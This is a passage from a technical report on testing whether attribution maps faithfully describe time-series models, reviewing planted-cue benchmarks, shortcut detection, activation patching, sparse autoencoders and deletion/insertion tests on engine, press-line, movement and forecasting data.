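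The main limit of all these tests is that a model need not use every planted cell, so a map that misses one may still be faithful. Ismail and colleagues made this point themselves, and Jang and colleagues add that a model is not guaranteed to rely on the points that generated the label.

A network can classify Ismail and colleagues' Gaussian data accurately while using very few of the planted cells. Each planted cell contains +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of three such cells has the wrong sign about 4% of the time, when the averaged noise exceeds 1.73 of its standard deviations. A network that used just three planted cells would therefore be about 96% accurate and pass the 95% rule, although a normal box contains more than 875 planted cells. A faithful map of this network would highlight only those three cells. If recall were calculated by counting cells,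 the map's recall would be below 0.4%.

Precision seems safer, since a highlighted cell outside the box contains only noise. But with autoregressive noise, even that cell can be useful. In one of the seven processes, each reading is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the previous reading removes most of the noise. For one sensor with a planted stretch of 20 steps, the best linear classifier has these weights, up to a common factor:

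- −0.9 on the cell just before the stretch and the cell just after it
- 0.91 on the first and last cells of the stretch
- 0.01 on each of the 18 cells in between.

The two cells outside the stretch are suppressor variables, like the outside thermometer in the compressor example. A gradient map would describe this classifier exactly, but almost half of its attribution would fall outside the planted cells, and most of the planted cells would receive almost none. Trained networks may not come close to this optimum, especially when they can use many other informative cells. Still, a low score against the planted cells can mean either that the map is inaccurate or that the network solved the task in an unexpected way.

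A high score also does not prove that a map describes the model, because a method that ignored the network and looked only for differences between the classes would find the planted cells every time. The tests are more convincing when the designer leaves the network few alternatives, for example by planting a single cue that it must use. The 2020 benchmark is also of little use for studying coupled sensors, because Ismail and colleagues drew the noise for each sensor independently.

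## Models built or probed so that their use of a sensor is known

To tell whether the map or the network missed a planted cell, researchers can establish which inputs the model uses before looking at the map. They can disconnect a sensor from the output so that the model cannot use it, or add an easy cue to the training data and confirm that the trained network fails without it. They can also switch off parts of the network and measure how the output changes.

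### Disconnected sensors

If a model computes f = A × B, its output does not depend on a third sensor, C, in the same window. An analyst can remove a trained network's dependence on C by setting to zero every weight that carries C's readings into the first layer. This works only if no earlier step mixes the sensors. For example, if the software first divides all the readings at a time step by their average, C still affects the output through that average.

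Once sensor C is disconnected from the model, any nonzero attribution score for C misdescribes the model, even if C closely tracks the other sensors. A method's definition determines whether it can make this error.

| Method | Score on a disconnected sensor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP | Always zero | The derivative is zero on every window |
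| Occlusion, marginal Shapley values from sampled orders | Always zero | Replacing the sensor never changes the output |
| DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | Zero if the first-layer weights are zero | The rules pass scores back through the weights |
| KernelSHAP and LIME with few sampled windows | Can be nonzero | The linear fit can assign an interaction to the wrong sensor |
| Conditional Shapley values | Can be nonzero | The sensor may be correlated with one that the model uses |
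| Learned masks | Can be nonzero | A mask that has to keep more cells than the model uses must include unused ones |
| Attention weights over sensors | Always positive | The usual formula never returns zero |

A small example reproduces the KernelSHAP error. If all three sensors read 1 and the baseline is zero, the model outputs 1 for the full window and 0 for the empty one, and KernelSHAP fits both exactly. If the software samples only two other windows, one keeping only A and one keeping only B, both outputs are 0, so the only linear model that fits all four windows gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 1. Adding the two opposite windows, which keep B with C and A with C, corrects the scores to ½, ½ and 0. An engineer can therefore use a disconnected channel such as C to get a rough estimate of the sampling error.

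Whether DeepLIFT is guaranteed to give an ignored sensor a score of zero depends on how the network ignores it. DeepLIFT can assign different scores to two networks that compute the same function. If a combined network subtracts one's output from the other's, its output is always zero whatever the sensors read, but DeepLIFT can still give some sensors nonzero scores.

This test only detects nonzero scores on sensors that the model ignores, so a map of all zeros passes. To check for missed sensors, an analyst needs a model with known nonzero weights. Even then, a score of zero may be correct. In a linear model, for example, a sensor's marginal Shapley value is zero when its reading equals its average.

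### A spike that gives away the label

Trained networks rarely ignore a sensor completely, but a designer can often make them depend on a chosen cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a shortcut as a model's use of a feature that correlates with the target but is irrelevant to the intended task. Networks tend to rely on such features over the relevant ones when the irrelevant features are simpler or less noisy.

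Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, planted a very simple cue in 40 two-class data sets from a public archive. They added a small spike at the first time step of every training series in one class, and left the other class and the test data unchanged. They trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, on each data set with and without the spikes and compared the test losses. The spikes clearly harmed 24 of the 40 networks. On GunPoint, a data set of hand movements, accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, no better than guessing.

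To detect the shortcut without test data, Ibarra and colleagues averaged the gradients of the training loss L over all series in a class c:

δ(t, c) = | average of ∂L / ∂x(t) over class c |

SAG(c) = largest δ(t, c) / Σ δ(t, c).

Averaging before taking the absolute value cancels gradients that point in different directions on different series, so a cue with the same effect every time stands out. The SAG score is the share of the total that falls on a single time step. Ibarra and colleagues reported a shortcut if the score was above 0.15. This threshold identified the spiked class in 19 of the 24 data sets and flagged none of the 24 networks trained without spikes. In four of the spiked data sets, the score also exceeded the threshold for the other class, which had no spike.

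The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because the highest score without a spike was 0.1457, just below the threshold of 0.15. This fixed threshold is also higher relative to an even share in longer series. If the gradients were spread evenly, each step would have a share of 1/24 in the shortest series and 1/900 in the longest, so the threshold is 3.6 times the even share in the shortest and 135 times in the longest. Ibarra and colleagues also left out the 16 data sets in which the spike did no clear harm. Those data sets would have shown whether the score flags a cue that is present but hardly used.

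The case study used a Sony AIBO robot dog walking on cement or carpet. Its accelerometer measures three directions, but the data set includes only the forward-and-backward one, in 27 training series of 65 readings each. Adding a spike to the start of every carpet series moved the largest gradients there and raised the SAG score for carpet from 0.05 to 0.18, so the map located the spike correctly in time. With only one channel, the test could not show whether the map would also identify the right sensor, and the same is true of the study's other data sets.

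### Production speed on a press line

The closest industrial case also uses single series. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, recorded sensor data from a high-speed press that makes metal parts, and trained a convolutional network to recognise defective runs. The press ran at different speeds, such as 80 and 225 strokes per minute. Speed does not affect part quality, but it changes the friction and forces, and so the shape of the curve. Because the normal and defective training runs had different speeds, the network could use speed to tell them apart. An expert marked the stretches of the curve that vary with speed.

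The network had a test accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.95 for one trained and tested on runs at the same speed. Its Integrated Gradients maps highlighted two of the stretches that the expert considered irrelevant. Kraus and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty on attribution in those stretches. Accuracy rose to 0.78, but the new maps highlighted further irrelevant stretches. Penalising attribution in four stretches raised accuracy to 0.82.

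A network could satisfy such a penalty by changing its map without changing what it uses. The rise in accuracy makes this less likely, since using speed did not help on the test data. The maps therefore seem to have been at least partly correct about what the network depended on. They were also incomplete, because the first maps did not show what the network would use once those two stretches were unavailable.

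Kraus and colleagues found the same problem when they planted two shortcuts in sleep recordings, one at a fixed time and one at a fixed frequency. Test accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.10. Penalising only the time shortcut gave an accuracy of 0.24, and penalising only the frequency shortcut gave 0.04, because the network switched to the remaining shortcut. Penalising both gave 0.48. On a machine with redundant sensors, removing one shortcut could likewise make the model rely on another sensor, though Kraus and colleagues leave multivariate series to future work.

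### Shortcuts that nobody was looking for

In the press study, an expert already knew which parts of the curve depended on speed, but an engineer inspecting a new model usually lacks this kind of knowledge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using images that included X-rays of children's hands, from which a network estimated the age group. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one age group.

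They measured reliance by adding the tag to images that the network had placed in other groups and counting the percentage it then moved to the tagged group. They classed the network as relying on the tag if this was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for the tag and two other cues. The equivalent for a machine would be to add the cue to healthy windows and count how many the model then labels as faulty.

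Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using an image similarity score on which identical maps score 1. Average scores for gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were between 0.65 and 0.67 for networks that relied on the tag, and still between 0.46 and 0.56 for normal networks. An engineer could easily mistake a normal network's map for evidence of a shortcut. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any input that has no effect, such as a disconnected sensor, so the normal networks must have kept some sensitivity to the tag, though too little to change most predictions.

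A map can reveal a cue only if the input contains it, and Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that the cue indicates. Someone who doesn't suspect a cue has no reason to choose such inputs. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and participants had no warning, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps raised doubts but didn't lead people to reject the model. With a warning, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3.

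*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), an earlier study revealed shortcuts in images without prior knowledge by clustering the maps of many inputs to find recurring patterns. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that this technique works poorly when the features are complex or one group is much smaller than the other. Maintenance data often have both problems, since faults are rare.

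Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series. The SAG score is a partial answer, because it can be used without knowing where the spike is. But it relies on the cue always being at the same time step, and would probably miss a longer pattern or one that moves.

### Switching off parts of the network

Attribution maps relate a model's inputs to its outputs but don't show the steps between them. *TimeSAE* distinguishes what a model encodes from why it makes a prediction, since a network can represent a feature without using it. Changing the internal representation of a feature and running the rest of the network can show whether the prediction depends on it.

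Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, did this with activation patching. Their network was a small Transformer that identified nine speakers from 25 time steps of 12 channels of speech data. It had three layers, each with eight attention heads, which are units that combine information from different time steps. The procedure was:

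1. Choose two recordings of the same speaker, one that the network classifies confidently and correctly and one that it gets wrong.
2. Run the network on the first recording and save the output of one layer, head or position.
3. Run it on the second recording, but insert the saved values at that point.
4. Measure the change in the probability of the correct speaker.

In the main example, the network gave the correct speaker a probability of 0.11. Patching all the heads in the first layer raised it by about 0.89, to nearly 1, and patching head 6 alone raised it by 0.68. When head 6 was patched one position at a time, the increases added up to only 0.43. Kalnāre and colleagues also combined the strongest individual patches. The first five raised the probability to 0.54, but adding a sixth lowered it to 0.48. This is direct evidence that the parts interact, so a single score per part cannot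 describe their joint effect.

A second pair of recordings again showed the largest effect in the first layer, but the strongest head was head 3, with an increase of only 0.19. Two pairs are too few to establish a general mechanism. In a small check on attention maps, head 6 attended mostly to a few time steps, mainly near the end, while the largest patching effects were at positions 1, 16, 21 and 23.

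Each of these positions already combines up to nine time steps, because three convolutional layers, with filters 5, 3 and 3 steps wide, come before the Transformer. The head then combines information from all the positions. Patching its output at position 21 therefore does not isolate the readings at step 21. The convolutions also mix the 12 channels, and Kalnāre and colleagues did not patch channels separately. An analyst could copy one sensor's readings from the first recording into the second, but this would be a form of occlusion and would not require access to the network's internals.

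*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) examined a much larger model, a version of the Chronos forecaster with 710 million parameters. Chronos forecasts one series at a time. Mishra trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's 1,024 internal values as 8,192 features and keep only the 64 largest at any moment. Each feature is meant to represent something recognisable, such as a sudden rise in level. To test a feature, Mishra set it to zero, converted the rest back into internal values, inserted them into the forecaster and measured the change in forecast error.

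Removing a single feature increased the error in all 392 tests. The largest increase, 38.6, came from a feature in the middle of the encoder (the part that reads the series), where many features responded to upward shifts in level. Removing 64 features at once from the middle of the encoder raised the error from 2.6 to 25.3, while removing 64 from its last layer lowered the error from 3.6 to 2.7. Mishra concludes that Chronos depends more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns. An input map could not establish this, because it can highlight a stretch of the series without showing whether the model responded to a jump or a cycle.

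The single-feature tests may also be flawed. In a larger run on the last layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with hardly any variation, yet removing all 200 together left it almost unchanged, at 3.58 instead of 3.59. If each feature mattered that much, removing them all should have had some effect. Much of the increase probably came from replacing the original internal values with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. Inserting the copy with every feature intact would separate this error from the effect of the missing feature. Another study named *TimeSAE*, on a different forecaster, MOMENT, reports that its autoencoder reproduced about 79% of the variance in the internal values. Replacing them with a copy of that quality could itself change a forecast.

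Kalnāre and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder. One of its features was most active when channels 2, 5 and 9 peaked together while channel 7 dipped, and the recordings that activated it most strongly all came from the same speaker. They found this pattern by inspecting the recordings and did not switch the feature off, so the pattern is evidence that the network encodes this information, but not that the network uses it.

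## Removing highlighted inputs from trained models

A removal test replaces the cells that an attribution map ranks highest in a window, then runs the model again. If the map ranks the cells correctly, this should change the output more than replacing the same number of cells at random. Anyone who can run the model can do this, whereas few engineers can plant a cue in their training data or switch off parts of a network. The test works on any trained model and needs no ground truth, which makes it a popular choice for real sensor data.

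### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose an attribution method has ranked the N cells of a window X, and X′ is a baseline window. Let X(k) be the actual window with its k top-ranked cells set to their baseline values. Let Z(k) be the baseline window with the same k cells restored to their actual readings. The two curves are

deletion: D(k) = | f(X) − f(X(k)) |

insertion: I(k) = | f(X) − f(Z(k)) |.

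A good ranking makes D rise early and I fall early. All rankings share the same end points, because replacing or restoring every cell gives the same window in any order, so rankings can differ only in the path between those points.

For the earlier example, f = (A2 − A1) × B2 with an output of 4 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients ranks the cells by absolute score in the order A2, B2, A1, B1. The random rows below are averages over all 24 possible orders.

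| Cells replaced or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Integrated Gradients order | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deletion, random order | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Insertion, Integrated Gradients order | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion, random order | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Replacing the top-ranked cell moves the output by 6, twice the random average, but once half the cells are gone, the ranked and random orders both give 4. Reporting only that deleting half the cells wiped out the entire output would therefore show nothing about the ranking. A removal score means little without the score of a random order on the same model. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) adds another control, removing cells in reverse rank order.

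Papers usually condense a curve into one number. Some read it at a single point, such as 20% of cells deleted. Others take the area under it, or the average change over all deletion steps, known as AOPC (area over the perturbation curve). Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, proposed a version for models that predict a quantity. It ranks the n inputs from the most positive score to the most negative, restores them in that order, and measures the area between the output and a straight line joining its end points:

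ABC = Σ f(Z(k)) − ½ (n + 1) [f(X′) + f(X)], where k runs from 0 to n.

If the model only adds up its inputs, a random order scores zero on average. With the interactions in the example, a random order scores −3.3, because a product contributes nothing until both of its cells have been restored, which tends to happen late. A matching deletion area, which starts with the inputs expected to lower the output most, shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. Hama and colleagues prove that the two areas of a random order always add up to zero on average.

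The shift can be large enough to mislead. One of their networks predicted a mass from 16 measurements of a particle collision, and the baseline was another collision chosen at random. A random order had an insertion area of 3.8, so plain gradients did worse than random with 1.7, although that score would look like a modest success on its own. Integrated Gradients scored 28.4 and KernelSHAP 30.4.

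Studies also differ in what they measure after removing inputs. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) uses the increase in prediction loss instead of the change in output, and others use the drop in accuracy. Both measures compare the prediction with the true answer. Suppose a model predicts 40 remaining cycles for an engine that has 20. Deleting the cells that caused the overestimate lowers the loss, so a map that correctly marks those cells gets a bad score. The change in output seems the better measure of what the model depends on.

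### Deleting cells, replacing a sensor, retraining without it

An analyst can replace the top-ranked cells, replace a sensor's whole channel, or remove the sensor from the data and train a new model. These are three different experiments, but people often treat them as one.

To test a ranking of sensors, an analyst has to replace whole channels in ranked order and compare the resulting curve with curves from random orders. With 17 channels, each order takes 17 runs per window. Replacing individual cells doesn't test the ranking, because the top 20% of cells in a 30-cycle window could be six cycles of every sensor or all 30 cycles of a fifth of the sensors.

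Retraining a model without a sensor shows whether the task needs that sensor, given the others, and not whether the original model uses it. The compressor model f = D − O uses the two thermometers and ignores the vibration sensor V, which also measures wear. In the earlier example, its output was 28 − 20 = 8. Replacing O with an average of, say, 15 raises the output to 13, and replacing V changes nothing. But if the analyst drops either O or D and retrains, the new model can use V and be just as accurate. No single sensor is therefore necessary for the task, even though f depends on both thermometers.

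Hama and colleagues ran tests with and without retraining on the same data and got very different results. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did far better than random when the network stayed fixed. They then replaced between 10% and all of the inputs, highest-ranked first, with average or most common values, and retrained the network each time. The loss rose almost in a straight line, so removing the highest-ranked inputs raised it about as much as removing the lowest-ranked ones. They suggest that the methods may have failed to identify the important inputs, or that the remaining inputs could substitute for the missing ones. The second explanation fits the collision data well, since eight of the 16 measurements can be derived from the other eight.

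### A removal study on C-MAPSS engines

An October 2026 preprint by Nguyen and colleagues applies removal tests to the engine data from the start of this report. They trained three small networks on FD001 and FD003: a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer. On FD001, the root-mean-square error was 18.7 cycles for the convolutional network, 15.5 for the LSTM and 16.1 for the Transformer. On FD003, where some engines have a fan fault, the errors were 19.7, 13.7 and 15.9 cycles, respectively. They describe the networks as ordinary predictors that are accurate enough to be worth explaining.

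The study computed Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps for the LSTM and used the attention weights of the Transformer's last layer as a third map. For 40 FD001 test engines, it ranked the cells by absolute score and set the top 5, 10, 20 and 40% to zero, which is the training average of each standardised sensor. It also restored the top-ranked cells to an otherwise all-zero window.

To measure stability, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the standardised readings, recomputed the map and correlated the new ranking with the original. They then trained a second LSTM from a different random seed and correlated its maps with the first model's.

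| Measure on FD001 | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in RUL, top 20% deleted (cycles) | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Remaining gap, top 20% inserted (cycles) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Rank correlation under 5% noise | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Rank correlation between two seeds | 0.634 | 0.559 | – |

The noise test didn't separate the methods, although their deletion scores differed by almost a factor of three. The seed results matter more for maintenance, because companies retrain their models. A correlation of about 0.6 means an engineer could see a noticeably different ranking of cells after a routine update. The two LSTMs may depend on different cells, in which case both maps could be right. Deletion scores for each seed's network would help determine whether they do, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report them.

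Nguyen and colleagues trained one LSTM on each of the two subsets with six operating conditions, FD002 and FD004, and tested 20 engines. The error was 17.9 cycles on FD002 and 20.4 on FD004. Deleting the 20% of cells ranked highest by Integrated Gradients moved the predicted life by 41.5 cycles on FD002 and 35.1 on FD004. With occlusion's ranking, it moved by 60.8 and 51.6 cycles. Nguyen and colleagues write that the ranking of methods does not reverse, but the two methods tied on FD001, while on these subsets the change for occlusion is almost 50% larger. Part of that difference may arise because occlusion scores cells by setting them to zero, and the test deletes them the same way.

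The low figure for attention is hard to interpret. It comes from the Transformer, which may be less sensitive than the LSTM to any deletion. Integrated Gradients and occlusion both work on Transformers, so a fair comparison would have been easy to run. Attention also gives every sensor the same score at a given time step. Deleting its top 20% of inputs therefore removes six complete cycles, and the other 24 still carry much the same information.

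The results don't include a random order either. If a model's output is a sum of separate contributions from its cells, replacing a random fifth of the cells with zeros causes, on average, a fifth of the change from replacing them all. If the full change were 63 cycles, a random order would score 12.6, the same as attention. A full change of 63 cycles is plausible, because a gap of 39 cycles remained after a fifth of the cells were restored using the attention map. Attention may therefore have done no better than chance. Integrated Gradients and occlusion probably did better than chance, but the size of their advantage is unknown.

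Absolute changes also do not show whether the predicted life went up or down. The direction matters for engines because the official C-MAPSS score adds 6.4 penalty points for predicting 20 cycles too many and 3.7 for predicting 20 too few.

The study deleted individual cells rather than whole sensors, which is a larger gap for an engineer who wants to know which sensor mattered. The seed correlations are also for cells, and sensor totals might agree better or worse. Nguyen and colleagues left out KernelSHAP because scoring every cell takes too much computation, but scoring whole sensors would have taken much less. They recommend that any heatmap filed with a work order include the model's accuracy, a deletion curve and a seed correlation. That would improve on current practice, provided the deletion curve is shown beside a curve for randomly chosen cells.

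### Eight quality measures for one engine network

In an earlier prognostics study, *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) compared five attribution methods on many measures. They used N-CMAPSS, the successor to C-MAPSS with realistic flights. Their convolutional network predicted remaining life from windows of 20 channels and 160 time steps. The methods were plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and two specific to neural networks, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM. LRP passes shares of the output back through the layers, and Grad-CAM uses the gradients at an inner layer to highlight regions of the window.

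For selectivity, one of their eight measures, they removed cells in groups of ten, from most to least relevant, and took the area under the curve of prediction errors. Averaged over 256 windows, the best scores were 0.835 for LIME, 0.800 for SHAP and 0.741 for Grad-CAM, ahead of LRP at 0.599 and plain gradients at 0.450. The LIME and SHAP scores are for perturbations that set readings to zero. With random noise instead, SHAP's score fell to 0.581, so the replacement value mattered about as much as the method. The results do not include a random map for comparison.

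Solís-Martín and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the best method because it had the highest value on five of the eight measures. The evidence for this is weak. Two of the five are ties at the maximum of 1. Two others are coherence, which is the change in prediction error after removing the *unimportant* cells, and congruency, which is the standard deviation of that change. On those definitions, a low value would seem better, and Grad-CAM had the highest. The fifth is stability, which measures whether similar windows get similar maps. Grad-CAM scored 0.653, against 0.554 for the best version of LIME and 0.226 for the best version of SHAP. Grad-CAM also had more chances to score well, because they searched its inner layers and a grid of two weights for the best settings.

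The stability of plain gradients was only 0.055. This can't be compared with the 0.98 that Nguyen and colleagues found for their three maps, because one measure correlates distances between different windows with distances between their maps, and the other compares a window with a slightly noisy copy of itself.

### Human movement data and the choice of referee

The most informative removal tests on multivariate classifiers use recordings of people exercising. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a data set of jumps with three acceleration channels and a data set of the military press, a weightlifting exercise, with eight channels that track the height of the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. The paper applies SHAP to the classifier ROCKET and dCAM to dResNet, a convolutional network. dCAM, which was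 designed for multivariate series, feeds the network the channels in many different orders and tracks how each channel's contribution changes with its position.

Serramazza and colleagues replaced the stretches each method highlighted and measured the fall in accuracy, scaled so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. On the press data, SHAP scored 1.00, dCAM 0.33 and a random map 0.07. On the jump data, SHAP scored 1.00, the random map 0.99 and dCAM 0.39. Without the random map, SHAP would have looked clearly best on both data sets. The researchers suspect that noise from the quiet stretches after each jump explains the jump result.

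However, the accuracy that fell was that of three "referee" classifiers trained separately on the same data, not that of the explained models. A stretch that matters to all three referees probably carries information about the exercise, which is relevant to the second of the three questions an engineer might ask about a heatmap, but the explained network may not use it. The set-up also favoured SHAP, because ROCKET was one of the referees and dResNet was not.

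The same problem affects their comparison of channels. ROCKET models trained on a single channel were most accurate with the elbows (about 0.60) and least accurate with the hips (below 0.40). SHAP ranked the hips last, whereas dCAM ranked them first. These accuracies don't show that dCAM was wrong, because dResNet might have relied on the hips. Replacing the hip channels in dResNet's input would have shown whether it did.

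A follow-up, *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024), used the explained models themselves. It replaced the top-ranked cells and measured the relative fall in the classifier's own score, with a larger fall indicating a better explanation. These are the results for ConvTran, a Transformer-based network, and ResNet, a convolutional one. "Sampled SHAP" is Shapley sampling.

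| Method | ConvTran, jumps | ConvTran, press | ResNet, jumps | ResNet, press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled SHAP | 0.777 | 0.754 | 0.648 | 0.583 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Occlusion | 0.615 | 0.648 | 0.531 | 0.534 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.536 | 0.486 | 0.420 | 0.485 |
| Gradient | 0.554 | 0.433 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.365 | 0.440 |

Random maps score between 0.37 and 0.50, so most of a typical score comes from damaging the input. The averages also somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because Serramazza and colleagues kept only the replacement values that gave a lead of at least 15% over a random map.

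On its own network, dCAM scored 0.469 on the jump data, compared with 0.385 for a random map. On the press data, it scored 0.358, compared with 0.349 for the random map. The referees therefore do not fully explain dCAM's poor result in 2023.

On synthetic data, by contrast, dCAM was by far the best at locating the planted cells in dResNet's input, with an average precision of 0.396 compared with 0.154 for occlusion. Yet its removal score was 0.393, almost the same as the random map's 0.391, while occlusion scored 0.667. Ismail and colleagues had found a similar conflict in their 2020 benchmark. dCAM may highlight where the signal lies, whether or not the network depends on those cells, while occlusion may highlight the cells to which the network is most sensitive.

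Serramazza and colleagues also used attribution to choose channels. The full press data have 50, for the horizontal and vertical positions of 25 body parts. They averaged ConvTran's attribution maps over all recordings, kept the eight highest-scoring channels and retrained several classifiers on those alone. ConvTran's accuracy barely changed, from 0.831 with all 50 channels to 0.828, and ResNet's rose from 0.615 to 0.746. Eight channels picked by experts did about as well (0.844 for ConvTran and 0.771 for ResNet), although the two selections share only three channels. Attribution was clearly useful for reducing the number of channels. But because two largely different selections supported similarly accurate models, accuracy after retraining cannot confirm that the original network used the selected channels.

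### Forecasting models

In removal tests on forecasting models, the ranking of attribution methods varies with the data set. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (*NVExplain*, August 2026) explained 72-step forecasts by the MOMENT model on four data sets. They scored time lags (how many steps back a reading lies) rather than sensors, and replaced the top-ranked of the last 128 lags with channel averages. A forecast step passed if it changed by at least a minimum amount and by clearly more than when they replaced random or bottom-ranked lags. Each entry gives the percentage of steps that passed, followed by the AOPC.

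| Method | ETTh1 (industrial) | Exchange rates | Influenza-like illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9; 0.115 | 17.3; 0.056 | 17.0; 0.038 | 7.4; 0.026 |
| Attention | 21.8; 0.229 | 13.3; 0.122 | 15.6; 0.061 | 54.2; 0.092 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8; 0.277 | 83.8; 0.173 | 76.1; 0.177 | 48.5; 0.067 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1; 0.393 | 67.6; 0.246 | 44.4; 0.074 | 64.8; 0.071 |
| NVExplain, main version | 99.1; 0.442 | 88.9; 0.279 | 67.1; 0.159 | 96.3; 0.160 |

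On both pass rate and AOPC, TimeSHAP scores better than Integrated Gradients on ETTh1 and Weather and worse on the illness data. On the exchange-rate data, Integrated Gradients has the higher pass rate and TimeSHAP has the higher AOPC.

The attention results also show a weakness in the random control. On ETTh1, removing the lags that attention ranked highest gave an AOPC of 0.229, twice the random figure, while removing those it ranked lowest gave 0.316. The attention ranking was therefore backwards, if anything. Both removals may have done more damage than random deletion because attention varies smoothly over time, so its top and bottom lags form unbroken stretches, while random deletion leaves intact neighbours beside most gaps. A fairer control for such maps would delete random stretches of similar length.

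Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, and its scoring formula gives a more specific reason for some suspicion of its lead. The main version scores a lag by summing how far the model's internal representation moved at each step between the present and that lag, with smaller weights for older steps. No term can be negative, so the sum never falls as the lag increases. If the software follows the printed formula, it ranks the lags in the same order for every window and every model, and the top-ranked lags always form a block at one end of the window. The method's high evaluation scores would then show mainly that replacing such a block disrupts a forecast. Simply deleting the latest readings would be a useful control.

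A method's average score can also hide large differences between series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested 30 series drawn at random from 174,685. Its attributions beat a random order on average, on both deletion and insertion, and the difference was statistically significant for every seed. But for deletion, the standard deviation across series was about as large as the average effect. An engineer with a heatmap for one window of one engine's data therefore cannot assume that it is as good as the method's average, and should run the deletion curve for that window.

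### Points on which the studies agree

Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values usually beat a random control in studies that included one and tested the explained model itself. This holds for house prices, particle collisions and human movement. It also holds for forecasts, with TimeSHAP used instead of plain Shapley sampling. The main exception is the LSTM in Ismail and colleagues' benchmark, for which no method clearly beat shuffled scores.

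Plain gradients gave inconsistent results. They scored below random on house prices and with ResNet on the jump data, and only slightly above random with ConvTran, but they produced some of the steepest falls in performance on Ismail and colleagues' convolutional network. Attention weights did poorly in both studies that tested them, although only Li and colleagues' study had a control.

KernelSHAP's results seem to depend on the number of inputs. Hama and colleagues computed it exactly with 16 inputs and used 120,000 samples with 38. It had the best or nearly the best score in both cases. On movement windows with more than a thousand cells, it was often close to random. When Serramazza and colleagues grouped each channel of their synthetic data into 5 to 20 chunks, KernelSHAP's average precision rose from chance level, 0.05, to between 0.13 and 0.23. Sampled SHAP gained more, rising from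 0.18 to 0.54 on ResNet. This supports scoring sensors, or long stretches of their readings, instead of single cells.

The best-performing method varies across the studies with the data set, the network and sometimes the summary score, and authors who test their own method tend to find that it performs best. None of the time-series studies here ranked whole sensors and then replaced them in that order in a fixed model. Their results support the claim that certain cells matter to a network's output. Engineers usually want to claim that the network relied on one sensor more than another, and that still requires a whole-channel test on the model in question.

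## How the removal test can itself mislead

Like every other removal test, a whole-channel test requires the analyst to put something in place of the removed readings, and the network responds to the substitute as well as to the removal. Researchers have found several ways this distorts the score, and some of their remedies create new problems.

### Replacement values

In the running example, f = (A2 − A1) × B2 equals 4 when sensor A reads 1 and then 3 and sensor B reads 4 and then 2. Setting A2 to zero changes the output by 6, and setting B2 to zero changes it by 4. If the machine's average readings are 2.5 for A2 and 4 for B2, replacing A2 with its average changes the output by only 1, while replacing B2 changes it by 4. A map that ranks A2 first therefore does better when the test uses zeros, and one that ranks B2 first does better when it uses averages. Replacing either value with the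 sensor's previous reading changes the output by 4, so the two maps tie.

Trained networks show the same reversals. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on two networks and four single-channel data sets. Their degradation score is the average gap between two curves, one from replacing the lowest-ranked readings first and one from replacing the highest-ranked first. The score is positive when the highest-ranked readings mattered more and negative when the ranking was backwards. For the InceptionTime network on Wafer, a data set from chip production, occlusion had the best score of the five methods (0.278) when zeros replaced the readings, but the worst (−0.204) when random noise with the same mean and spread as the series replaced them. GradientSHAP scored 0.050 with zeros and had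 the best score with noise (0.177).

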